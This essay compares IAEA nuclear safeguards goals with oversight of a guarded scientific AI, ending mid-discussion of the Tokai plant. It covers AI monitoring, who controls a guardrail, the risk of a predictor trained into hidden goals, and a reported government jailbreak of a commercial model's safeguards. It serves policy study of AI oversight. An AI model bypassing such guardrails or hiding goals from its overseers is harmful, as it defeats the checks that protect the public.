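# Nuclear safeguards goals as a model for detecting weapons misuse of a guarded scientific AI

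## What nuclear safeguards promise, and what a guarded scientific AI is

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not taking material from them to build weapons. Its accounting, inspections and analysis are called safeguards. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member state except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept them. In planning safeguards, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and it aims to detect a loss of plutonium in the forms closest to weapons use within about a month.

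A comparable worry about artificial intelligence is that an organisation might one day hold an AI that answers scientific questions far better than human experts can, keep it under guard for good reasons, and then use it for weapons work. The IAEA can specify how much plutonium matters and how soon someone should notice that it is missing. It is unclear whether anyone could do the same for an AI's answers. An answer has no mass to measure, and a person who has read it can repeat it to others, so the comparison may fail early. Whether it does depends on what safeguards promise and what exactly the guards would be protecting.

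### What the IAEA undertakes to detect

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), cited by specialists as INFCIRC/153, is the template for safeguards agreements under the treaty. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and adds "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". It doesn't specify how many kilograms are significant or how many days count as timely. The IAEA set those figures separately.

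Diversion means removing declared material from peaceful use, either for weapons or, in the paragraph's wording, for "purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, the IAEA can raise the alarm when plutonium is missing and the state cannot explain where it went, without first finding a bomb workshop. A significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out.

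Paragraph 28 commits the IAEA to detecting diversion and deterring it through the risk of detection, but not to stopping it. Inspectors have seals and cameras but no power of arrest, so they cannot prevent a government from taking its own plutonium. Detection gives other governments a warning, ideally early enough to act on. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) concedes that absolute assurance is impossible and offers "credible assurances" instead. It also calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects deterrence to grow with the ability to detect. The numerical goals therefore apply only to detection, and nobody has a figure for how many potential diverters were deterred.

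For states with agreements of this kind, the glossary lists three detection tasks for the IAEA: finding diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. An AI inspector would similarly look for misuse of declared answers, undeclared sessions on a declared machine, and an undeclared second copy of the AI.

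### Who keeps the books and who checks them

An older IAEA account of the system calls the agency an "objective international auditor", and the division of labour resembles that of a company audit.

Under INFCIRC/153, the state must first run a national system that accounts for all its nuclear material. The system is organised into material balance areas, zones where staff can measure what enters, leaves and stays. The state sends the IAEA a report of each inventory change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred, and a balance report within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. If the state has reason to think it has lost more material than an agreed limit, it must tell the IAEA without delay.

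Each day, staff of the operator, the company or institute that runs a plant, weigh and sample the material and record each batch. But the state has the legal duty to arrange for these records and to ensure they are kept for at least five years.

IAEA inspectors then compare the state's reports with the plant's records, test the instruments and, where the state has agreed, attach seals and install their own equipment. They also measure the material themselves, which is essential because false reports and records can agree with each other. For each material balance area, the IAEA calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the difference between the recorded and measured amounts, and states how accurate the figure is.

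If the explanations do not satisfy the IAEA, it can call for a special inspection beyond the routine ones. Its Board of Governors can also report a state to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. The Board does not have to prove diversion first, which puts real pressure on a state to keep accurate records.

In this system, the state that might be cheating also provides the initial evidence. INFCIRC/153 allows this and sets up a system of independent measurement to check that evidence.

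### An AI that predicts and does not act

The AI in the comparison takes its shape from a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning and the scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, called it a Scientist AI and divided it into two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data and gives each theory a weight. The weight rises with how well the theory fits the data and falls steeply with the length of its description. An inference machine then takes a question and returns the probability of a proposed answer by averaging over the theories:

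P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and no third comes close. One gives an 80 per cent chance that a compound is toxic, and the other gives 10 per cent. The system would report the average, 45 per cent. Nobody can calculate this average over every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate it.

Bengio and colleagues propose this design because they fear AI agents, which are systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and means of acting on the world to escape human control. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the system's actions to returning probabilities. Such a system could still help a chemist choose an experiment, or estimate whether another AI's planned action would hurt anyone.

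No scientific AI as powerful as the one imagined here is known to exist. LawZero is still developing the core components of its Scientist AI, and on July 27, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker Nvidia to train and evaluate them at scale. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. Such a system may never be built in this form, but governments could consider the question of inspecting its custodian before anyone has one and a stake in the answer.

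### What the 2026 safety case covers

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) offer one for the predictor, the component that returns the probabilities, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They claim that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals.

They start from a complaint about ordinary training, which rewards a model for answers that people like and so may teach it to steer people. The predictor's training would never use the effects of its answers as a reward. It would fit a fixed body of data, and in that data "someone claimed X" would stand apart from "X is true", so that the system could learn from human writing without taking on human aims. To cause the kind of harm the authors have in mind, a predictor would have to understate danger in a coordinated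 way across many queries. Predictors like that are rare, the argument runs, and nothing in the training searches for them. Under stated assumptions this gives a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error. C is the factor by which training might accidentally increase that share. To use invented figures, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous at every level of error and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. The real values are unknown. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small, but for one central step, preparing the training data, they provide only a list of requirements and no finished algorithm.

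Ordinary program code around the predictor controls what the system releases, and part of that code is a guardrail. Before an answer goes out, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail converts both estimates to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by more than a threshold, α, the guardrail withholds it. With α set at the natural logarithm of 10, the guardrail would withhold any answer whose release would multiply the odds of the harm by more than ten.

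Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude from the safety case people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm and agents that someone might build on top of it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, also notes that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse.

That is a fair limit for a mathematical paper, but it leaves out the case that would concern a weapons inspector, a user who wants help designing a weapon. Honesty does not protect against such a user, because a predictor without goals of its own has no more reason to mislead a weapons designer than a vaccine researcher, and the more accurate it is, the more the designer gains. The protection comes from the guardrail, whose owner chooses α, decides which harms count and has the authority to change the code. The 2026 paper sensibly requires that the criteria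 be explicit and audited, but an owner that appoints its own auditor could meet the requirement and still do as it liked. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues had already listed weapons design among the ways a user could exploit a Scientist AI. They proposed a guardrail with a "predefined threshold" and added that technical measures would not be enough without law, regulation and treaties.

Control of the guardrail is already an issue with ordinary commercial models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the company decided which cybersecurity requests the model would refuse and which vetted users could make them anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a general way past the safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute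 could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. The concern in that case was that customers would bypass the guardrail, which a developer that wanted the answers for itself would not need to do.

### Misuse by the custodian

The custodian is the body that holds the scientific AI, decides who may question it and keeps its records. Custodian misuse occurs when the custodian, or insiders acting with its authority, question the AI to advance weapons work. A ministry that runs the system for energy research and assigns a team to ask it weapons questions would be a clear case. So would a laboratory director who uses her own access rights to ask such questions with her superiors' consent. Like diversion, custodian misuse presupposes a promise of peaceful use, because without one an inspector has nothing to verify.

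Theft is a separate problem, in which someone steals a copy of the model from the custodian and runs it elsewhere. Locks, guards and computer security protect against this. Nuclear practice makes the same distinction, with states protecting their plants against thieves and safeguards used to monitor the states.

Customer misuse is a different case, in which an outsider with permission to use the AI asks it for something harmful. The custodian can read the logs, tighten the guardrail and close the account, and usually has good reason to do so. An employee who defies the custodian's rules belongs in the same group, since the custodian's controls also work against that employee. The custodian and an outside inspector both want to stop thieves and bad customers. But when the custodian itself misuses the AI, the party under suspicion keeps the logs and sets the threshold.

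### Where the parts match and where they do not

| Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for a scientific AI | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| State, which declares its material and might divert it | Custodian, which declares its uses and might misuse the AI | Fair. A custodian may be a company, a laboratory or a state, and it also does the operator's job |
| Nuclear material | Answers | Doubtful. Answers have no mass and no agreed unit, and people can copy them |
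| Facility | The computers that run the AI, with the points of access to it | Fair, unless a second copy runs elsewhere |
| Books, which inspectors compare with measured stock | Log of questions, answers and users | Doubtful. No physical stock exists to compare with the log |
| Inspector (the IAEA) | Outside inspector | Good as a role. The legal right of access would need an agreement of its own |

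Safeguarding knowledge has a legal precedent, which slightly narrows the mismatch over material. The IAEA's statute, as quoted in the IAEA glossary, lists "information" alongside materials, equipment and facilities among the things safeguards may cover, and some older agreements for specific items can include it too. Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards on nuclear material end once it is consumed, diluted beyond use or practicably irrecoverable, but an answer from the AI never reaches that point. A weapons team can use the answer repeatedly and still have it, and an inspector who finds a copy has not taken the knowledge back. It is also unclear what inspectors would count instead of kilograms, whether questions, sessions or the amount of help the answers give.

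Accounting may be a worse problem. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount measured, and a gap between them calls for an explanation. A log of questions put to the AI provides only the records. If the custodian omits a session, a later inventory won't reveal it. An outside inspector would need a second quantity that doesn't depend on what the custodian writes down, such as computing time, and would need to know how closely it tracks the answers that matter.

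## How the nuclear goals were set: 8 kilograms and one month

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 does not specify amounts or deadlines. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts from outside the IAEA's staff, submitted estimates for both in 1977 after several years of work. The demand for timely warning was by then three decades old, and in its original form it had required more than inspectors could deliver.

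### Timely warning before there were inspectors

The IAEA (1983) dates the nuclear sense of the word "safeguards" to 1945. In November of that year, the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada warned against spreading specialised knowledge of atomic energy before anyone had devised safeguards acceptable to all nations. They were then concerned with information, which is more like an AI's answers than plutonium is.

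American planners soon concentrated on plants and materials instead. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which advisers to the US government wrote in 1945 and 1946, separated "safe" nuclear activities from "dangerous" ones. It called for international control of the dangerous ones and a system that would give "early, unambiguous and reliable signals" of a nation moving towards atomic war. The lecture slides of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) summarise the report as arguing that inspections alone could not prevent military diversion and that prevention required timely warning. The report therefore proposed that an international body own the dangerous plants. A government that wanted the material would then have to seize it, and other governments would see that happen.

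Governments never carried out the plan. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states and companies run their own plants and the IAEA audits them, so the IAEA took on early warning without the arrangement that would have made it easy.

In 1978, a year after SAGSI submitted its figures, the US Congress wrote "timely warning" into law in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and supplier countries had agreed to sell several more states the technology for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The Act sought to restrict such exports. When another country wanted to reprocess fuel over which the United States had a right of consent, the Act also required the US government to consider whether it would learn of a diversion well before that country could turn the plutonium into an explosive device. *U.S. Law,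 Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) describes the years from 1978 to 1996 as a "systematic dismantling" of the standard, during which the US government gave certain trading partners long-term consent in advance.

Paragraph 28 uses the phrase "timely detection", which can mean merely that the inspector notices a diversion within a fixed period. The American term "timely warning" means a warning that leaves someone enough time to respond. Much of the later criticism of SAGSI's deadlines comes from people who wanted that time to respond.

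### What SAGSI put numbers on

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts how the group identified four terms in the IAEA's objective that needed a number. Two were the significant quantity (SQ) and the detection time, which is how long a loss of one SQ may go unnoticed. The third, detection probability, is the chance that inspectors find such a loss, and it partly defines the phrase "risk of early detection". The fourth, false alarm probability, is the chance that a test signals a loss when nothing is missing. Paragraph 28 does not mention false alarms, but the other three numbers would mean little without a limit on them, because inspectors could catch every diverter by raising the alarm at every plant.

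SAGSI offered its values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating how well they went, and the IAEA accepted them as such. They don't set how much material a state may take. A government that diverts 1 kilogram of plutonium to a weapons programme has broken its agreement, even though the IAEA plans its inspections around a loss of 8 kilograms. An inspectorate that takes five weeks to notice a diversion has missed the one-month goal but hasn't breached any obligation.

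The IAEA also needed the numbers for reporting to its Board of Governors. In 1977 it began to summarise the conclusions of its inspection reports for the Board, and its *Bulletin* described SAGSI as external consultants helping to formulate the criteria for evaluating those reports. Without goals, the staff could have told the Board how many visits they had made but not whether the visits were enough. In *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards*, Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough (1978), all IAEA staff, still described the wider system of criteria as work in progress. Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA developed the detailed version, called the Safeguards Criteria, which specifies how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of plant.

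When the IAEA explained in 1983 why governments had singled out nuclear material for international safeguards, it gave the destructiveness of the weapons as the main reason. It added that most nuclear materials are easy to detect and to measure accurately, unlike conventional explosives, poison gases or bacteria. In the early years they were also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries. SAGSI could therefore choose a number of kilograms and expect inspectors to be able to weigh them. Anyone who sets goals for the custodian of a scientific AI would have to choose the same four numbers without the same assurance that inspectors could measure what they were checking.

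### How much is significant

Uranium occurs in several isotopes, forms of the element with different atomic weights. Safeguards concentrate on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises this share, and the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched once it reaches 20 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA also classes material as direct-use if it could go into an explosive device without further enrichment or time in a reactor, and as indirect-use if it could not.

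In its 2022 glossary the IAEA gives these values:

| Material | Category | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct use | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233, an isotope that reactors make from thorium | Direct use | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
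| Thorium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes |

The values are the same as in the 2001 edition, and the two main uranium figures go back at least to the first edition of 1980. Technology, the number of plants and the IAEA's legal powers all changed in those four decades, so the table has probably stayed the same partly because it is hard to revise.

Each SQ includes an allowance for the material a state would unavoidably lose in processing. People often call an SQ "a bomb's worth". For example, Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, describes an SQ as enough for one crude bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to that shorthand and to the equally common claim that an SQ is the minimum a bomb requires. On his reading, an SQ is a figure for planning inspections, and whether a particular government could build a bomb with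 less is a separate question.

The shorthand also leads to bad arithmetic. Before a nuclear security summit in 2012, the White House announced that it had removed more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from over ten countries, "enough for 16 nuclear bombs". That figure apparently came from dividing 400 by 25. But *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012) pointed out that the SQ refers only to the uranium-235 in the material. Some of the uranium was of Soviet origin and enriched to only 30 or 40 per cent. If the average was 36 per cent, the shipments contained 144 kilograms of uranium-235, or fewer than six SQs.

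Dalnoki-Veress and his co-authors, all specialists in the field, also tried to find out where the 25 kilograms came from. They knew that a panel of experts had recommended the figure and allowed for processing losses, but they had seen no further discussion of what kind of device the panel had in mind. This makes the figure hard to criticise fairly, because a critic can show that it doesn't match some assumed weapon but can't show that the panel misapplied its own assumptions.

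### From conversion times to deadlines

To decide how quickly inspectors should notice a loss, the IAEA starts from the conversion time, which is the estimated time needed to turn a given form of material into finished metal components for a weapon. Material that is closer to that form has a shorter conversion time. The conversion times below appear in both the 2001 and 2022 IAEA glossaries, and the timeliness goals are the ones the IAEA published in 2001.

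| Material at the moment of diversion | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

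The times are this short because the IAEA assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has made, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The times cover only the work on the material itself, not transport to the conversion plant, assembly of the device or anything after that.

Those assumptions describe a government that has everything a weapons programme needs except the nuclear material. Few countries with a power reactor are likely to be in that position. The IAEA applied the assumptions to all of them because its Safeguards Criteria were based on the premise that it could not rule out such preparations in any state, whatever else it knew about the country. The premise was also politically useful because inspectors could treat Belgium and Libya alike without having to say which they trusted.

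The conversion times are cautious, but the goals are less so. One month is longer than the slowest estimate for unirradiated plutonium, which is three weeks. Three months and one year match the slowest estimates in their rows. If inspectors noticed a loss on the last day the goal allows, a well-prepared state could already have finished its components, or could be finishing them that day. None of the goals leaves time for other governments to react.

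The IAEA uses the SQ and the deadlines together to set an inspection goal for each plant. The quantity component covers a balance period, the interval between two physical stocktakings. At the end of the period, inspectors should be able to conclude that the state has not diverted 1 SQ or more, including by small amounts at a time. The timeliness component covers the abrupt removal of 1 SQ, which inspectors have to look for between stocktakings. Taken literally, a one-month goal means twelve checks a year at a plutonium store, a three-month goal means four at a spent-fuel pond, and a one-year goal means one for low-enriched uranium.

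Cochran reported in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied. In 2012, Roberts concluded that the IAEA rarely met its timeliness goals and that it was unclear how accurately anyone measured its performance against them. Detailed evaluations were not public, so outsiders cannot easily check either claim.

### Whether the month still applies

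The IAEA has since changed the meaning of detection time, one of SAGSI's four terms. In 2001 it defined the term as the maximum time allowed between a diversion and its detection. This was a limit on the inspectors, and in most countries it was supposed to roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA allowed longer times in states where it had concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activities existed.

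In the 2022 edition, detection time is an estimate of the time available to detect a step in an acquisition path, the sequence of steps by which a state could obtain 1 SQ of weapon-usable metal. The IAEA now works out the plausible paths for each state as a whole, so detection time has become an estimate about a particular state. Planners use it to decide how often to inspect.

The difference can be large. Suppose a country holds spent fuel but has no reprocessing plant, and analysts think it would need fourteen months to build one and extract the plutonium. Under the 2001 default, inspectors would aim to notice missing fuel within three months. Under the 2022 definition, the time available would run from the diversion to the end of the path, which is more than a year, so planners could justify fewer visits. They would also be relying on a judgement about how fast the country could build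 a plant, which the 2001 default did not require.

In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA still links inspection frequency to its "timeliness detection goals" and still defines a timeliness component of the inspection goal. But the chapter that defines SQs and conversion times no longer has an entry for the three goals, and it omits their figures of one month, three months and one year. The IAEA still relies mainly on the Safeguards Criteria for states without a customised plan. For states with one, it sets performance targets instead, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of 1 SQ within some period.

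One month is therefore best understood as a default for separated plutonium. It was the published figure in 2001, and the IAEA has not published a replacement in the glossary. Outsiders would find it hard to establish how many plants it applies to today, because the plans for individual states are internal documents.

### How many cans to check

The amount and the detection probability together determine how much work an inspector has to do. Suppose a vault contains 500 sealed cans, each with 1 kilogram of plutonium according to the records. Checking every can would take a long time, so the inspector measures a random sample. In its 2022 glossary the IAEA gives the basic formula for the size of that sample, rounded up to a whole number:

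n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of cans. β is the inspector's accepted chance of missing the diversion, so a detection probability of 90 per cent means a β of 0.1. D is the smallest number of cans a diverter must empty to get the goal amount. Inspectors calculate D by dividing the goal amount by the amount in each can and rounding up. Here, 8 kilograms divided by 1 kilogram per can gives 8 cans.

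If the inspector draws n cans at random, the chance of missing a particular emptied can is 1 − n/N, and the chance of missing all D emptied cans is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The formula is approximate because each can drawn slightly changes the odds for the next, but the error is small in this case. The exact detection probability for a sample of 126 cans is 90.4 per cent.

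The table gives the results for 500 cans at the three detection probabilities that the IAEA calls high, medium and low. The last two rows show what would happen if the goal were smaller.

| Plutonium per can and goal amount | D | 90% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg per can, 8 kg goal | 8 | 126 | 42 | 14 |
| 4 kg per can, 8 kg goal | 2 | 342 | 147 | 53 |
| 1 kg per can, 4 kg goal | 4 | 219 | 80 | 28 |
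| 1 kg per can, 1 kg goal | 1 | 450 | 250 | 100 |

With 1 kilogram in each can, checking about a quarter of the vault gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the eight empty cans. With 4 kilograms in each, emptying only two cans removes 8 kilograms, and the inspector has to check more than two-thirds of the vault for the same chance. If the original 500 kilograms were in 125 of these larger cans, the inspector would need to check 86, which is fewer cans than before.

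A detection probability means little unless the period it covers is known. The low setting, which looks weak for a system meant to catch bomb-makers, performs better over a year. If the inspector returns every month, checks a fresh random sample of 14 cans each time, and the missing material stays missing, the chance of finding the loss is 20 per cent on the first visit, 49 per cent after three visits and 93 per cent after twelve. That takes 168 checks over the year, against 126 for a single visit at the high setting. But the inspector would miss the loss on the first visit four times out of five, and the one-month goal called for finding it then.

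These figures assume that the inspector's instrument detects every emptied can it measures. The IAEA warns that an inspection's actual detection probability may be lower than the one used to choose the sample, because the instrument may miss a defect. If it detected an emptied can only nine times out of ten, the 90 per cent in the first row would fall to about 87 per cent. Where measurement error is not negligible, the IAEA divides the sample among methods of different precision.

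Inspectors compare measured totals with recorded ones and decide whether a gap is too large to be measurement error. The false alarm probability is the chance that they will decide it is when no material is missing. In 2001 the IAEA usually set this probability at 5 per cent or less, and in 2022 it gave 1 per cent as an example. In 1,000 tests at honest plants, a 5 per cent rate would produce about 50 false alarms and a 1 per cent rate about 10. Each would set off an investigation of a government that had done nothing wrong. Governments resent the bad publicity and the extra attention to industrial secrets, as Roberts notes, and if the false alarm rate stays constant, more inspections lead to more of these disputes. But with the same instruments, lowering the rate means missing more real diversions, because inspectors need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm.

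### The dispute over the amounts

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, has criticized the SQs since at least the 1990s. In his 2005 paper, Cochran recalled an earlier report in which the NRDC found the values for direct-use material not "technically valid or defensible" and proposed cutting them by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium value to roughly 1 kilogram. According to Moore, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, compared with the IAEA's 8, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

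The two official bodies use figures for the same metal that differ by a factor of two because they have different jobs. A department that guards its own stocks can plan for the most capable opponent it can imagine. The IAEA needs a single table that applies to every country, and if it set a lower value for more skilled governments, it would have to rank its members by their ability to build a bomb. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues find the case for lowering the SQ convincing, at least in some contexts, but still defend it as an internationally agreed reference point that doesn't depend on the design skills of a particular state or group.

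The stronger defence is about cost. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium SQ to 4 kilograms would require inspections about twice as often, with a huge effect on the budget of an agency that many already consider underfunded. Doubling is a reasonable guess for a plant where plutonium accumulates at a steady rate, since half the amount builds up in half the time. In the vault of 500 cans, inspectors would have to check 219 cans instead of 126 for the same 90 per cent chance of detection. With NRDC's eightfold cut, they would have to check 450.

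The IAEA has little spare capacity to absorb this. Roberts found that the number of SQs under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of inspection days stayed about the same. Member states were reluctant to approve larger budgets, and the prevailing policy was zero real growth.

Lowering the SQ without raising the budget would change less than either side of the argument suggests. An inspector who still checked 126 cans would have the same chance as before of finding any given loss: about 90 per cent for 8 kilograms, 69 per cent for 4 and 25 per cent for 1. Inspectors would catch no more diverters with a goal of 4 kilograms, but the IAEA would have to report a 69 per cent chance of detection instead of 90. That might embarrass its members into paying for more inspectors, which may be the best argument for the change.

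The same figures show that a state that took half an SQ from this vault would still run a substantial risk of detection. However, they assume that instruments can reliably recognise an emptied can, and this assumption doesn't hold at a plant that handles powders and liquids in bulk. Moore, who defends the SQ as a planning figure, accepts that the system arguably has a "hole" if a state can divert enough for a weapon without detection at current levels. He wants the IAEA to keep the risk under review and to adjust the values if keeping them becomes too dangerous.

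### Too long and too short

The one-month goal is harder to defend, because critics can argue that it is too long or too short. Cochran accepts the IAEA's estimate that converting plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components takes 7 to 10 days, which he finds consistent with American experience in 1945. He is puzzled that the goal for detecting the loss of that metal is a month. Under the IAEA's assumptions, a state could finish its components about three weeks before an inspector on a monthly schedule arrived.

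Yet he also considers both the conversion time and the month far too short for diplomacy. Before anyone can put pressure on the state, the IAEA's staff have to report to the Board of Governors, and the Board has to report to the UN Security Council. Cochran doubts there would be time even for these reports. Roberts similarly argues that nobody can rely on the system to react quickly enough after inspectors have found a diversion.

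The two complaints sound contradictory, but they fit together. For a warning to be useful in the sense of the 1978 Act, the time to detect the loss and the time to respond must together be shorter than the conversion time:

detection time + response time < conversion time

Suppose, for illustration, that governments need 60 days to agree on and carry out a response. For low-enriched uranium, with a conversion time of twelve months, inspectors would have about ten months to notice the loss, and the IAEA could meet the condition by slightly tightening its one-year goal. For plutonium metal, with a conversion time of ten days, inspectors would have to notice the loss 50 days before it happened, which no inspection schedule or better camera could make possible.

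The one-month goal is easier to defend if few states are as well prepared as the IAEA assumes. A government that still had to build a conversion plant would need much longer than ten days, so a month's delay in detection might leave plenty of time to respond. But this defense relaxes the IAEA's assumption that states are prepared, which the agency adopted because it did not want to guess which ones were. Late detection also has some value, since it tells other governments what they are facing, and the prospect of it may deter diversion.

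For a state that is ready, the only remedy is to lengthen the conversion time by keeping plutonium in forms that take months to use, such as unreprocessed spent fuel. Congress pursued this idea in 1978 when it restricted reprocessing. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had started from the same difficulty when it proposed taking the dangerous plants out of national control.

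## Large fuel plants, where measurement error exceeds the goal

The vault of 500 sealed cans was an easy case, because an inspector could measure any can and say whether the plutonium was there. Large fuel plants handle nuclear material in bulk, as liquid, powder or gas moving through pipes and tanks. Inspectors must estimate the total from many measurements, each slightly wrong.

Large fuel plants include reprocessing, enrichment and mixed-oxide (MOX) plants. MOX plants blend plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make new fuel. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, counted about 25 such fuel plants operating worldwide. *Unsafeguardable*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), an American research group, describes bulk plants such as these as the hardest for the IAEA to safeguard.

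### The material balance

At each physical stocktaking, the plant closes its books with one equation:

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 7,500, sends out 7,450 and finds 530 at the end. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kilograms, or two and a half significant quantities (SQs).

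In a store of sealed items, MUF should be zero, and any other result means someone has made a mistake or removed something. In a bulk plant, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF. Scales and chemical analyses have errors. Powder sticks to the insides of equipment, and staff may not be able to measure this "holdup" without taking the equipment apart. Some plutonium leaves in scrap and waste, which are hard to measure because they are uneven. MUF can even be negative, when staff find more material than the books record. Theft and diversion would also add to MUF, but inspectors can't tell the cause from the figure alone.

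Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard deviation, σ, which describes how far measurement error alone typically pushes the result from zero. The IAEA publishes the σ it expects for each type of plant, as a percentage of the amount of material in the balance. It expects 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. The values are higher for separate stores of scrap (4 per cent) and waste (25 per cent). The IAEA derived these values from operating experience in the 1970s, and its 2022 glossary still lists them.

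At a plant that handles several tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent amounts to many SQs, even though it would be respectable in most chemical industries.

### The smallest loss a balance can reveal

If a plant has lost nothing, its MUF will vary from one balance to the next around zero, roughly in the bell curve of a normal distribution. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, the inspector raises an alarm only when MUF is above 1.645σ, because 5 per cent of the curve lies beyond that point. If L kilograms are missing, the whole curve shifts upwards by L. For 95 per cent of the shifted curve to lie above the alarm level, its centre must be a further 1.645σ higher. The smallest loss that meets both conditions is therefore:

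L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the smallest loss that could be reliably detected at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With a measurement error of 1 per cent and one stocktaking a year, it was 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 SQs (Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). Dividing by 3.29 gives a σ of about 75 kilograms, which implies that roughly 7,500 kilograms of plutonium pass through the plant each year.

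With that σ, the alarm level is 123 kilograms. If 8 kilograms are missing, the alarm goes off only if measurement error adds at least another 115. That is 1.54σ, and errors that large occur about 6 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives the chance of detecting larger losses.

| Plutonium missing in a year | SQs | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
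| 80 kg | 10 | 28% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 69% |
| 246 kg | 31 | 95% |

Checking the accounts would catch a loss of one SQ only slightly more often than raising an alarm at random one year in twenty. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms with 95 per cent probability would require σ to fall to 2.4 kilograms, or about 0.03 per cent of the plutonium handled. Measurements would need to be about thirty times better than the IAEA expects.

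Lyman argues that the limit on false alarms that the IAEA's advisers recommended in the 1970s is too cautious for an age of nuclear terrorism. He notes that after the attacks of September 2001, people accepted more false alarms at airports in return for better security. That is a reasonable argument about values, but a higher limit would not help much here. If the inspector tolerated a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, the chance of flagging an 8-kilogram loss would rise to only 23 per cent. Nearly all the extra alarms would be false, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

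### Tokai: plutonium in the gloveboxes

The plants at Tokai, in Japan, show how long a discrepancy can last in a country that cooperates with inspectors. A MOX plant opened there in 1988, and staff soon noticed that plutonium was sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which they handled it. The operator, PNC, and Los Alamos National Laboratory built a system to measure this holdup without opening the gloveboxes. Its measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15 per cent.

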